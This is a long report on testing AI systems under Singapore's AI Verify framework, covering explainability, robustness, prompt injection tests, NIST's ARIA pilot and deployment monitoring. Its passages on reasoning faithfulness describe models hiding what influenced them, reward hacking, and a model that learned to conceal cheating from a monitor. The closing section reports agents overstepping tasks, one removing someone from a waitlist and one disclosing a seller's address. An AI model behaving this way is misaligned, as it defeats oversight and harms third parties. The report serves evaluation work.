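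Item 2.2.1 applies to traditional and generative AI. Its outcome is that the organisation prefers models that are easy to interpret, such as decision trees, or that can better explain their output. An organisation that chooses a less explainable model documents its rationale, the risks and the trade-offs. It also applies explanation techniques over time, and the AI Verify Foundation suggests counterfactual prompts and word clouds for this. But the evidence covers only the choice of model, so an organisation could mark Yes without keeping any record of the techniques.

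This is the only explainability item for generative AI. A bank that replaced its logistic regression with a language model would no longer have to run an attribution tool. It would have to write down why it made the switch, but that would not explain any of the model's decisions about applicants.

There is a reasonable technical argument for the difference. Attribution methods divide a numerical output among a model's inputs, but a chatbot's output is text, and its inputs are hundreds or thousands of words. The argument is weaker for a language model that only answers yes or no to loan applications, because a tester could run a perturbation test on each detail of an application. A counterfactual prompt does this for a single case.

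In its introduction to the principle, the Foundation acknowledges that it may be impossible to explain how a black-box model produced a particular output. In that case, an organisation may need other measures, such as accountability and transparent communication.

### When attribution methods disagree

Researchers have known for several years that different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlations between methods were below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features' importance in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

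Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) describes two main causes. The first is how a method treats features that have a combined effect. In the worked example, income alone adds 0.20 and postcode alone adds 0.15, but together they add 0.40. SHAP splits the extra 0.05 equally. Another method, PredDiff, measures how much the prediction falls when one feature is missing, so it counts the extra 0.05 twice and gives 0.25 to income and 0.20 to postcode.

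The second cause is correlation between features. Suppose a model uses occupation but not gender, and the two are correlated. The "marginal" version of SHAP gives gender an attribution of zero, while the "conditional" version can give it part of occupation's attribution. A lender could truthfully publish either result, though the two would leave very different impressions.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they share settings such as the background data. This is a good reason to report the settings with the chart, but it doesn't solve the problem for an applicant who receives one explanation and cannot know that another was available.

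Recent studies have found that explanations can also change when the decisions hardly do. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and replaced exact ages with age bands. In each of the six conditions tested, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% had a large change in their SHAP attributions without any change of class. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases, was less sensitive to the age bands but 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when rerun on the same data.

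Explanations can differ between models too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP to compare different types of model that made the same predictions, and found differences in which features mattered. Two banks could therefore refuse the same applicants and give them different reasons, each accurate for its own model.

A company that tries several attribution methods can choose the chart that looks best, much as it can choose the most favourable fairness metric. Answers to item 2.1.1 would be more informative if they included the method, the background data and the results of a repeat run. A repeat run is useful because a feature ranking that changes between runs is a poor basis for telling people why they were refused.

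### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together.

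Individual studies from the same period had mixed results. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found that heatmaps helped experts with visual inspections. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports that in a personnel selection task, whether the AI's advice was correct strongly affected performance, and explanations did not protect people from bad advice.

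Later evidence is still mixed. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 people classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance.

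Fluent explanations from language models can make people trust wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants predicted people's incomes or students' results with help from GPT-4o. Adding a written explanation to the AI's prediction didn't significantly change their accuracy. Participants who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI more often, and an exploratory analysis suggested that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones.

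The type of task may account for some of the conflicting results. In one study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles. The participants' accuracy was 37.0% without help, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. The explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

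A further study by the same team gave 80 participants logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI answered 60% of the questions correctly.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
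| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Participants who saw the language model's explanations did better than the AI, plausibly because they could check each step of a verbal argument against the question. A loan officer who sees that income contributed 0.225 to an applicant's risk has nothing comparable to check that number against.

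Feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues. When people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, they and the AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. When people also learned the correct answers, the combination scored 0.30 above, although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result.

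If feedback is the reason, lending is a difficult case, because a loan officer may wait years for feedback on an approved loan and gets none on a refusal. A lender that wants its explanations to improve decisions should therefore compare loan officers' decisions with and without the explanations, using past applications with known outcomes. Neither of AI Verify's explainability items requires this comparison.

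### When a language model writes its own reasons

Language models can produce explanations without an attribution tool. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls this text faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. This definition doesn't require the reasoning to be correct, and even a sound argument is unfaithful if the model based its answer on something else.

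The best-known test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A language model that screens loan applications might likewise be influenced by an applicant's name but mention only income.

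*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine open-weight models to estimate when each model settled on its answer, across seven benchmarks. The estimated point often differed from the point at which the answer appeared in the text. In the most common mismatch, the model had already settled on an answer but kept writing what looked like reasoning towards it. All nine models were fairly small, so the largest models may behave differently.

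According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier studies found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right. Written reasoning can also help people catch misbehaviour. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes 2025 OpenAI research on a model that cheated by ending tests early. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating, while one that also read the model's reasoning caught 95%.

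Training can destroy this advantage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model learned to stop mentioning the shortcuts. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

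The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without visible reasoning to penalise, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

Google's result matters for anyone who accepts a model's written reasons as evidence. Two models could write equally convincing reasons for refusing a loan even if only one developer had penalised its model for mentioning shortcuts. A deployer can't tell from the text which model was penalised. It would need the developer's documents on how the model was trained, which item 2.2.1 doesn't specifically request.

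Models may also do some of their reasoning outside the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. A model's written reasoning can explain less as the model does more of its work this way.

### Interpretability research and documentation

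Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings directly. Optimists expect their methods to eventually provide what neither attributions nor written reasons can. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Goodfire built probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal states as input, to detect this signal in real time. Such a probe could work even when the model's text doesn't mention the cheating.

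The reasons for relying on documentation for now are mainly practical. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which a company using a closed model over a network doesn't have. A probe also tests for something its designers have already defined. Detecting reward hacking, for example, is a very different task from listing the reasons for refusing one applicant. In its 2025 framework, the AI Verify Foundation described mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal mechanisms, as "still nascent".

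Developers can already use probes to look for specific kinds of misbehaviour, and a future edition of AI Verify could include the results as technical evidence. Most deployers will have to rely on documentation for now, but they should supplement it with counterfactual prompts, which don't require access to the model's internals or depend on the model's account of itself.

For consequential decisions such as loans, a lender can also avoid much of the problem by choosing a simpler model, the option preferred under item 2.2.1. In a logistic regression with a few well-chosen inputs, anyone with the coefficients can calculate exactly how each input affects the predicted risk. The lender may lose some accuracy but can measure how much by testing both models on the same past applications.

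## Robustness: performance under changed inputs and conditions

Robustness is the extent to which a system keeps working properly when its inputs or conditions change. A lender that compares two models on past applications learns how they perform on those applications exactly as staff recorded them. But new applications will contain typing errors and blurred documents, a few will be deliberate attempts to mislead the model, and they may come from different kinds of people.

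According to the *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a robust system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". No test could establish that, so testers have to decide which circumstances matter for the system they are testing.

### Five kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example for a lender | What a tester can measure | Place in AI Verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | Small errors in recorded incomes | Accuracy before and after adding random errors | Item 6.1.1 |
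| Natural corruption | A blurred photo of a payslip | Accuracy as the blur gets worse | Image corruption tests in the toolkit |
| Worst-case adversarial change | An applicant who alters just the details that will tip the decision | The smallest change that produces an error, or the share of attacks that succeed | Boundary attack in the toolkit; items 6.6.1 to 6.6.3 |
| Shift in the population served | More self-employed applicants than before | Accuracy on data from the new population | Item 6.2.1, without a tool |
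| Inconsistency between repeated runs | A language model that approves an application on Monday and refuses the same one on Tuesday | Agreement between runs | Item 3.6.1, under reproducibility |

A good result for one kind of change is weak evidence of how a system will handle others. ABC Company's logistic regression gives the same prediction every time it receives the same application, so it would get a perfect score for consistency. But its accuracy fell by almost half when the software altered the data.

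Random and worst-case changes can also have very different effects on the same model. Suppose a model adds up 100 inputs and approves anyone whose total reaches a cut-off. One applicant is 30 points short. If random errors raise or lower each input by 1 point, they mostly cancel out. The total typically moves by about √100 = 10 points, and the chance that it rises by 30 or more is about 0.2%. But a fraudster who can alter every input can get approved by raising each one by just 0.3 points, because 100 × 0.3 = 30.

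A shift in the population can reduce accuracy even if every input is correct. Suppose a lender's model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 75% of self-employed ones. If 15% of applicants are self-employed, its overall accuracy is 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 75% = 92%. If that share rises to 50%, accuracy falls to 85%. A noise test on the original applicants wouldn't predict this drop. The lender could have found the problem by testing the two groups separately, or by testing the model on data from a region or year left out of training.

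Combining all five results into one score would require a lender to decide, for example, how much accuracy on noisy data it would give up for more resistance to fraud. Lenders that take most applications through an anonymous website might reasonably decide differently from those that meet every applicant. With separate results, each lender can check for the kind of failure that worries it most.

### Added noise and the boundary attack

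Item 6.1.1 compares a traditional AI model's accuracy with and without added noise, but lets the organisation choose the type and amount of noise. A lender, for example, could add so little noise that hardly any predictions change.

For tabular data, the AI Verify Toolkit runs a more demanding test called a boundary attack, described in the AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox*. The software first adds a large amount of noise to a case, enough to make the model misclassify it, then reduces the noise for as long as the model still gets the case wrong. The altered case ends up near the model's decision boundary, where a slightly different input would get a different prediction. The attack needs only the model's outputs, so it works the same way on any type of model.

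The most useful result of such a search would be the size of the change that makes the model fail. A model that fails only when an applicant's income is wrong by $20,000 is more robust than one that fails when it is wrong by $200. But the AI Verify Foundation lists only the accuracy on the original and altered data, the number of altered cases, and the number of cases for which the search failed as outputs. Because the software deliberately looks for alterations that fool the model, accuracy on the altered data is hard to interpret without knowing how large the alterations were.

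This makes ABC Company's result hard to interpret. If the software used a boundary attack, the fall from 50% to 26% may reflect how often the search succeeded more than how the model would perform on inputs with ordinary errors. On a test set with equal numbers of people who default and people who repay, random noise that destroyed all the useful information would leave accuracy at about 50%, the same as guessing, whereas an attack can push it towards zero.

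The boundary attack originated as a test for image models, and the AI Verify Foundation advises caution when using it on tabular data, for which it is "not well-tested". A photo remains plausible after small changes to its pixels, but similar changes to a loan application could produce impossible values, such as 2.4 children or a gender code halfway between the two that the model knows. The foundation nevertheless lists the attack as the toolkit's only robustness method for tabular data, and its guide *Robustness Tests* demonstrates the attack on a sample credit dataset.

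Lenders should therefore also run a simpler noise test. They could check a sample of past applications against payslips to measure the typical error in recorded income, then add errors of that size to the test data. The resulting drop in accuracy would be much easier to explain to a customer.

### Blur, rain and compression

For images, the toolkit has a separate set of tests for natural corruption. The AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* divides them into four groups:

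| Group | Corruptions |
| --- | --- |
| General | Gaussian, Poisson, and salt-and-pepper noise |
| Blur | Defocus, Gaussian, glass, horizontal motion, vertical motion and zoom |
| Digital | Higher and lower brightness, higher and lower contrast, compression, random tilt and saturation |
| Environmental | Rain, fog and snow |

The software applies each of these 19 corruptions at five levels of severity and calculates the model's accuracy at each level. A full run produces 95 accuracy figures, plus one for the original images. The toolkit plots them as lines, which show whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses at a certain point.

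An average of the 95 figures would be a poor summary for most users. A lender whose model reads photos of payslips should care about blur, tilt and compression but not snow, while the priorities for a traffic camera would be almost the reverse. The corruptions are also simulated, so good results in artificial fog are only moderate evidence of good results in real fog.

### Counting the cases that change

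Suppose a lender tests its model on 200 applications, then adds noise to the same applications and tests it again. Accuracy falls from 92% to 85%, or from 184 correct predictions to 170. The loss of 14 is a net figure, because the noise makes 20 right predictions wrong and six wrong predictions right.

An exact paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the 26 predictions that changed. If the noise had no overall tendency to help or harm the model, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to six would be

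*p* = 2 × [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,6)]/2²⁶ = 2 × 313,912/67,108,864 ≈ 0.009.

C(26,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 26 changes. A result this uneven would be rare by chance, so the noise probably makes the model worse.

The two accuracy figures alone are not enough to calculate this. The same fall from 92% to 85% is consistent with very different numbers of changes:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Predictions that change | *p* |
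| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 0 | 14 (7%) | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 6 | 26 (13%) | 0.009 |
| 30 | 16 | 46 (23%) | 0.054 |

A test that ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two unrelated sets of 200 people would give a *p* of about 0.03 in every row. It would understate the evidence in the top two rows and overstate it in the bottom one.

The paired count also matters to the applicants. If the model only predicts "default" or "repay", 26 people in the original example receive a different prediction because of noise that should have been irrelevant, which is nearly twice the drop of 14 in correct predictions.

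A low *p* doesn't mean the drop is large. The 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly 1.96 × √(26 − 14²/200)/200, or 4.9 percentage points, so the true drop could be from about 2 to 12 points. The lender has to decide how large a drop is acceptable. It should also repeat the test with new random noise, since one set of errors may happen to affect an unusual number of borderline applicants.

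McNemar's test is suitable for random noise and natural corruption, but it adds little to the results of a boundary attack. The attack searches for input changes that cause errors, so there is no reason to expect as many predictions to change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Item 6.1.1 calls only for a comparison of the two accuracy figures, and the toolkit's listed outputs don't include the paired counts. A lender that wants these counts needs to save the model's prediction for every case before and after the change.

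### Rewording, typos and repeated runs

For generative AI, item 6.1.1 involves running a benchmark, altering its prompts and scoring the new answers with the same metric. The alterations can be synonyms, typos, punctuation changes or adversarial changes. A paired count also works here if the tester can mark each answer as right or wrong.

Someone has to check that each alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged. "Can I return headphones?" and "Can I send headphones back?" should get the same answer from a shop's chatbot. "Can I return opened headphones?" may need a different answer. If so, a tester who used it as a rewording would count a correct answer as a failure. This is a particular risk when another language model writes the alterations.

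IMDA distinguishes robustness from consistency, which means that results remain stable when a tester repeats the same evaluation under similar conditions. It suggests running the evaluation several times, at least on a representative subset of the prompts. If the results vary a lot, the evaluation may be too unstable to support confident conclusions.

The overall score can be stable even when individual answers are not. Suppose two chatbots each answer about 90 of 100 questions correctly in each of five runs of a test. One always gets the same 90 right and the same 10 wrong. The other has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in each run, so it will answer about 59% (0.9⁵) of the questions correctly all five times. Its developer should work on making it more consistent, while the developer of the first should look at the 10 questions it always gets wrong. Testers need to save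 the individual answers from each run to tell these cases apart.

### Resistance to prompt injection

A prompt injection is text written to override an application's instructions or safeguards. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it somewhere the application will read, such as a web page or an uploaded file, and an innocent user may trigger it by asking an ordinary question. A filter that screens only users' messages can miss indirect attacks.

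IMDA suggests testing for indirect injections by listing the outside sources an application reads, adding documents with embedded instructions to a test version of those sources, and making normal requests that cause the application to read those documents. The application passes if it treats the embedded instructions as information and doesn't follow them.

The most common metric is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. IMDA also recommends measuring how well the application does its normal job, both with and without an attack. The following invented results show why:

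| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | 4% | 0% |
| Normal tasks completed without an attack | 92% | 92% |
| Normal tasks completed during an attack | 88% | 15% |

Chatbot B never obeys the attacker, but it stops being useful. Anyone who could edit a page it reads could effectively shut it down for other customers. A bank might still prefer chatbot B if the chatbot has access to account details, because a leak would be worse than an interruption.

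An attack success rate either counts partial successes as complete ones or ignores them. IMDA's alternative, the attack success value, measures how closely the output matches what the attacker wanted. It gives more detail, but the tester has to define the attacker's goal more precisely.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Fourtitude, which supplies customer service chatbots in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, wrote 68 questions on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. The testing firm AIDX used language models to generate 680 adversarial prompts from these questions, and applied 10 attack techniques. The test's coverage still depended heavily on the original questions, since a subject missing from them would probably be missing from the prompts too.

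Fixed sets of attacks become outdated as attackers invent new techniques, so IMDA recommends adding red teaming. It calls these tests "necessary but insufficient" for cybersecurity, because attackers may also exploit ordinary software flaws or tamper with training data.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

In the tests above, the tester controls how the inputs change. People who use an application for their own purposes may behave in ways no tester thought of. NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme tries to measure performance under these conditions too. Five organisations submitted seven applications for its pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

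The tests used three scenarios, each standing in for a different kind of risk. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without revealing the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. Meal Planner suggested food that fit a person's diet, to represent risks from personalisation. Pathfinder gave travel advice, to represent the risk that a model confidently states something false.

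NIST tested the applications at three levels. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people used them for realistic tasks, such as planning a meal around their own preferences. Red teamers and field testers also completed questionnaires.

Seven trained annotators assessed 508 dialogues in total and found some of the judgements difficult. Before calibration, they considered whether an application had broken one of its rules 741 times, and couldn't tell in 111 cases.

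The pilot's main metric is the Contextual Robustness Index. NIST (2025) uses "contextual robustness" to mean the ability to maintain performance in varied real-world contexts, taking users' expectations into account. The published scores cover one application in each scenario. They run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk that the application is not valid and reliable.

| Testing level | Pathfinder application | TV application | Meal planner |
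| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how the index combines the data:

1. NIST converts each annotator's label and each questionnaire answer to a score from 0 to 10.
2. It averages the scores for each question, then averages the questions to get one score from annotators and one from users. For field testers' answers, it uses medians.
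3. It averages the annotators' and users' scores for each testing level. Model testing has no users, so only the annotators' score counts.
4. The overall score is the highest of the three levels.

In field testing, the meal planner scored 3.56 from annotators and 2.03 from users, an average of 2.80. Its overall score is 6.30 because NIST used the highest result from the three levels of testing, which came from model testing. Averaging the three would have given 4.16.

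Taking the highest score prevents two good results from hiding a bad one, but it also means the least reliable test may determine the result. NIST's fixed list for Meal Planner had only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores came from small samples.

### Why the results differ between testing levels

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's gap. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may have performed poorly on single automated prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled real use.

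The detailed scores suggest that users' leniency explains only part of the difference. Annotators answered the same five questions about the scripted prompts in model testing and the conversations in field testing. Their scores averaged 6.30 for model testing and about 2.84 for field testing. On whether the application failed to work as claimed, the score was 9.00 in model testing and 1.88 in field testing. The scripted prompts may explain the gap, because some begin with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant", which make sense only in a longer conversation.

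The TV application's gap has a different cause. On the five shared questions, the annotators' average rose only from 2.29 to about 2.88. Most of the increase to 4.29 came from field testers, who gave the application risk scores of 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but 0 for spoilers. The application seems to have avoided spoilers but given people too little of the information they wanted, and three fixed questions about *Friends* did little to reveal this problem.

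These comparisons are between tests of the same application. NIST warns against comparing the three applications with one another, because each had a different task. The overall scores don't show that the meal planner is more than twice as risky as the Pathfinder application, especially since red teaming determined Pathfinder's score and model testing determined the meal planner's. Comparing two meal planners on the same tests would make more sense, but NIST would first have to estimate the uncertainty in the scores, which it didn't do in the pilot.

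NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also rules out using ARIA for certification or oversight. The programme is still developing. On 18 September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

### Limits, reviews and safeguards

Only one of AI Verify's 10 robustness items is a technical test. The others mostly cover decisions an organisation has to make before or after testing.

Items 6.3.1 and 6.4.1 are about documenting a system's intended uses, risks and limitations. A test might show that a model reads payslips well at the first two levels of blur and badly at the other three. The lender still has to decide what to do about this, and could write in the model card that staff must request a new photo if the text is blurred. That would prevent many errors without improving the model.

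Under item 6.5.1, the organisation has a process for deciding when a change is large enough to require a new review of robustness. The process highlights changes in the code, input data and outputs, including performance metrics. AI Verify doesn't specify how large a change must be to require a review. A lender could set its own triggers, such as any retraining of the model or a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of self-employed applicants. Without specific triggers, staff may keep deciding that each change is too small to matter.

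Items 6.6.1 to 6.6.3 concern attacks on a live system. The organisation considers training methods that make the model more resistant, monitors requests for suspicious patterns, and acts against suspicious users, for example by limiting their requests or suspending their accounts. Monitoring and user restrictions can work even if the model is easy to fool. A boundary attack normally needs many attempts on each case, so a limit of five applications per person would make it much harder. The toolkit wouldn't detect this improvement, because it tests a copy of the model without the surrounding system.

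Item 6.7.1 covers a policy for monitoring the system and validating it periodically, before and after launch. The suggested evidence includes alerts when a system crosses a threshold, and pausing the system where that is safe. AI Verify also advises organisations to flag decisions made while performance was below the threshold, so they can reconsider those decisions and compensate people for any harm. A lender, for example, can do this only if it has recorded which applications the model assessed during that period.

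For generative AI, item 6.7.2 adds a policy for checking the sources and citations in a system's output. A chatbot could give the same answer to every rewording of a question and cite the same non-existent document each time.

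## From the tested model to the deployed system

In a robustness test, the tester changes the inputs and keeps the system the same. After release, the system, its users and the staff who act on its output change too. IMDA's January 2026 Starter Kit focuses mainly on reaching baseline safety and reliability before an application goes live. How long those pre-release results remain useful depends on what changes afterwards.

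### What has to stay the same

The share of requests that end in an uncorrected mistake depends on which requests people make, how often the application gets each kind wrong, and how many of the mistakes somebody catches. In symbols, it is

Σ wₖ × eₖ × (1 − cₖ),

where wₖ is the share of requests of kind *k*, eₖ is the error rate on them, and cₖ is the share of those errors that a person or a filter catches. A test before release often estimates only the error rates.

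For example, a shop might use an AI assistant to draft replies to customers' emails. At launch, 80% of the emails are simple questions, and 2% of the replies to them are wrong. The other 20% are about refunds, and 10% of the drafts for those are wrong, but staff check these drafts and catch three-quarters of the errors.

| Situation | Calculation | Uncorrected mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% × 0.25 | 2.1% |
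| Half of the emails are about refunds | 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% × 0.25 | 2.3% |
| The refund policy is out of date, so 30% of refund replies are wrong | 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% × 0.25 | 3.1% |
| Staff stop checking | 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% | 3.6% |
| All three changes | 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% | 16% |

Each change does little damage by itself, but together they make mistakes almost eight times as common. A shop that reviewed the changes one at a time could reasonably call each one minor and never repeat its tests.

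Error rates can rise without anyone retraining the model. An assistant that looks up documents before it answers will repeat whatever an outdated document contains. If a developer adds an instruction to keep replies short, the assistant may start leaving out exceptions. A stricter filter or a new version of the underlying model can change the replies too. The shop can log its own changes to documents, prompts and filters, and its contract can require the vendor to announce new versions.

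Changes in people's behaviour are harder to track because they aren't recorded in software logs. A sale may bring in customers with different questions, and staff who haven't seen a mistake for months may stop reading the drafts closely.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how organisations could test generative AI applications in real settings. Testing took place in March and April, according to the AI Verify Foundation's timeline, and the findings followed in May.

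The pilot had 17 deployers and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest were in eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Some deployers and testers joined as pairs, while the Foundation matched others. Each application had to use at least one language or multimodal model and be live or intended for release. The tester had to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application, not only its model.

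Of the 17 applications, nine were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Most were for staff, such as an email generator for wealth managers at Standard Chartered. In 12 of them, a person was involved between the application's output and its effect.

The AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot reached three conclusions that bear on whether test results hold in use:

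- **Context determines what to test.** A clinical application can tolerate far fewer invented facts than a staff helpdesk can. The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except for general risks such as toxic content.
- **Suitable test data rarely exist.** Finding or creating them was a challenge for 13 of the 17 applications. Testers simulated cases for 10 applications and used application-specific data for nine. For an anti-money-laundering assistant from Tookitaki, the testing firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries and introduced missing values, wrong numbers and logical errors.
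- **Human experts are necessary throughout.** They narrowed down the risks, labelled data, checked automated evaluators and interpreted results. Language models acted as judges for 14 applications, and people reviewed results for 13. Organisations tended to underestimate how much of the experts' time this would take.

Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, because deciding what to test had taken up much of the time. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total, over two to four weeks. A bank could repeat that much work every year, but probably not after every change to a prompt.

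IMDA and the Foundation did not ask for the test results, which may have made companies more willing to take part. The pilot therefore provides evidence about how to design tests, but not about how well the applications performed or whether the results predicted later failures. In the pilot's successor, the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), participants are expected to publish limited details, including how they decided which results were good or bad, but the results stay confidential.

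### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends follow-up for each patient, based on American guidelines. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) reports that the tests covered the accuracy and clinical safety of the application's summaries. The hospital had historical records for test data, but people had to annotate them again before the testing firm, SoftServe, could automatically compare the application's output with them.

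The first test, an output test, compared the application's recommendation and key facts with a medical expert's version and used a language model to score the quality of the summary. SoftServe then added two component tests. One compared the facts the application had extracted with the expert's list. The other ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree, a set of fixed rules, to see what recommendation they implied. Both component tests used ordinary code instead of an AI judge.

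The additional tests help to locate a fault:

| Extracted facts | Application's recommendation | Likely problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Matches the decision tree | None found |
| Correct | Differs from the decision tree | The application misapplies the guideline |
| Wrong | Matches the decision tree | The application misreads the reports |
| Wrong | Differs from the decision tree | Both steps fail, although the errors may cancel out |

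An average quality score could easily hide a serious error. A summary that gets nine facts out of ten right might score 90%, but the Foundation notes that a wrong polyp count can invalidate the whole summary. The component tests are also useful after release. When the guidelines change, the hospital can update the decision tree and find which recommendations are now wrong without asking an expert to relabel every record.

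SoftServe's lessons included sending cases with low confidence scores to a person and adding citations so that reviewers could find the source of each fact. How much this helps depends on the reviewers. If 60 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, the confidence score flags 40 of them, and clinicians correct all 40, then 2% of the summaries remain wrong. If busier clinicians later correct only half of the flagged errors, 4% remain wrong. A test of the application alone would find a 6% error rate in either case.

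### An airport's chatbot

Changi Airport's AskMax is a public chatbot, so nobody checks its answers before travellers read them. The airport worked with two testing firms and began with the failures that mattered most to it and its users, rather than a long list of possible AI risks.

Guardrails AI invented typical users with help from the airport's staff, then had people and language models generate large numbers of realistic and unusual questions. It looked for made-up facts, toxic content and unnecessary refusals. PRISM Eval ran automated red teaming in six areas of content safety, using multi-turn conversations. It was one of only two testers in the pilot that used tens of thousands of test cases or more.

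The airport measured false refusals as the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. This share depends on the mix of requests, so it can change sharply after release even if the chatbot doesn't. For example, a chatbot might wrongly refuse 5% of legitimate requests and correctly refuse every request outside its remit. In a test with 800 legitimate requests and 200 outside its remit, it makes 240 refusals, of which 40 (17%) are wrong. If only 20 of every 1,000 real requests are outside its remit, it makes 49 wrong refusals and 20 correct ones, so the figure rises to 71%. The share of legitimate requests refused is 5% in both cases, which makes it a better metric for comparing the test with real use.

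Invented users are a sensible choice before launch, when there are no real conversations to use. After launch, the airport could compare the invented users' questions with those of real users and add any that Guardrails AI had missed. The Foundation warns that some applications don't keep detailed enough records for this, and that organisations may first have to remove personal information.

### Agents can reach the right result in the wrong way

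Chee reports that an AI agent in Australia, asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that only checked whether the customer got a place could have counted this as a success. In another case, Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller in Canada and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

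Long tasks also make small error rates matter more. If an agent takes 50 steps and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, its chance of completing the task without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. It may notice and correct some of its mistakes, but it can't always undo them. For example, it can't take back an address it has disclosed to a buyer.

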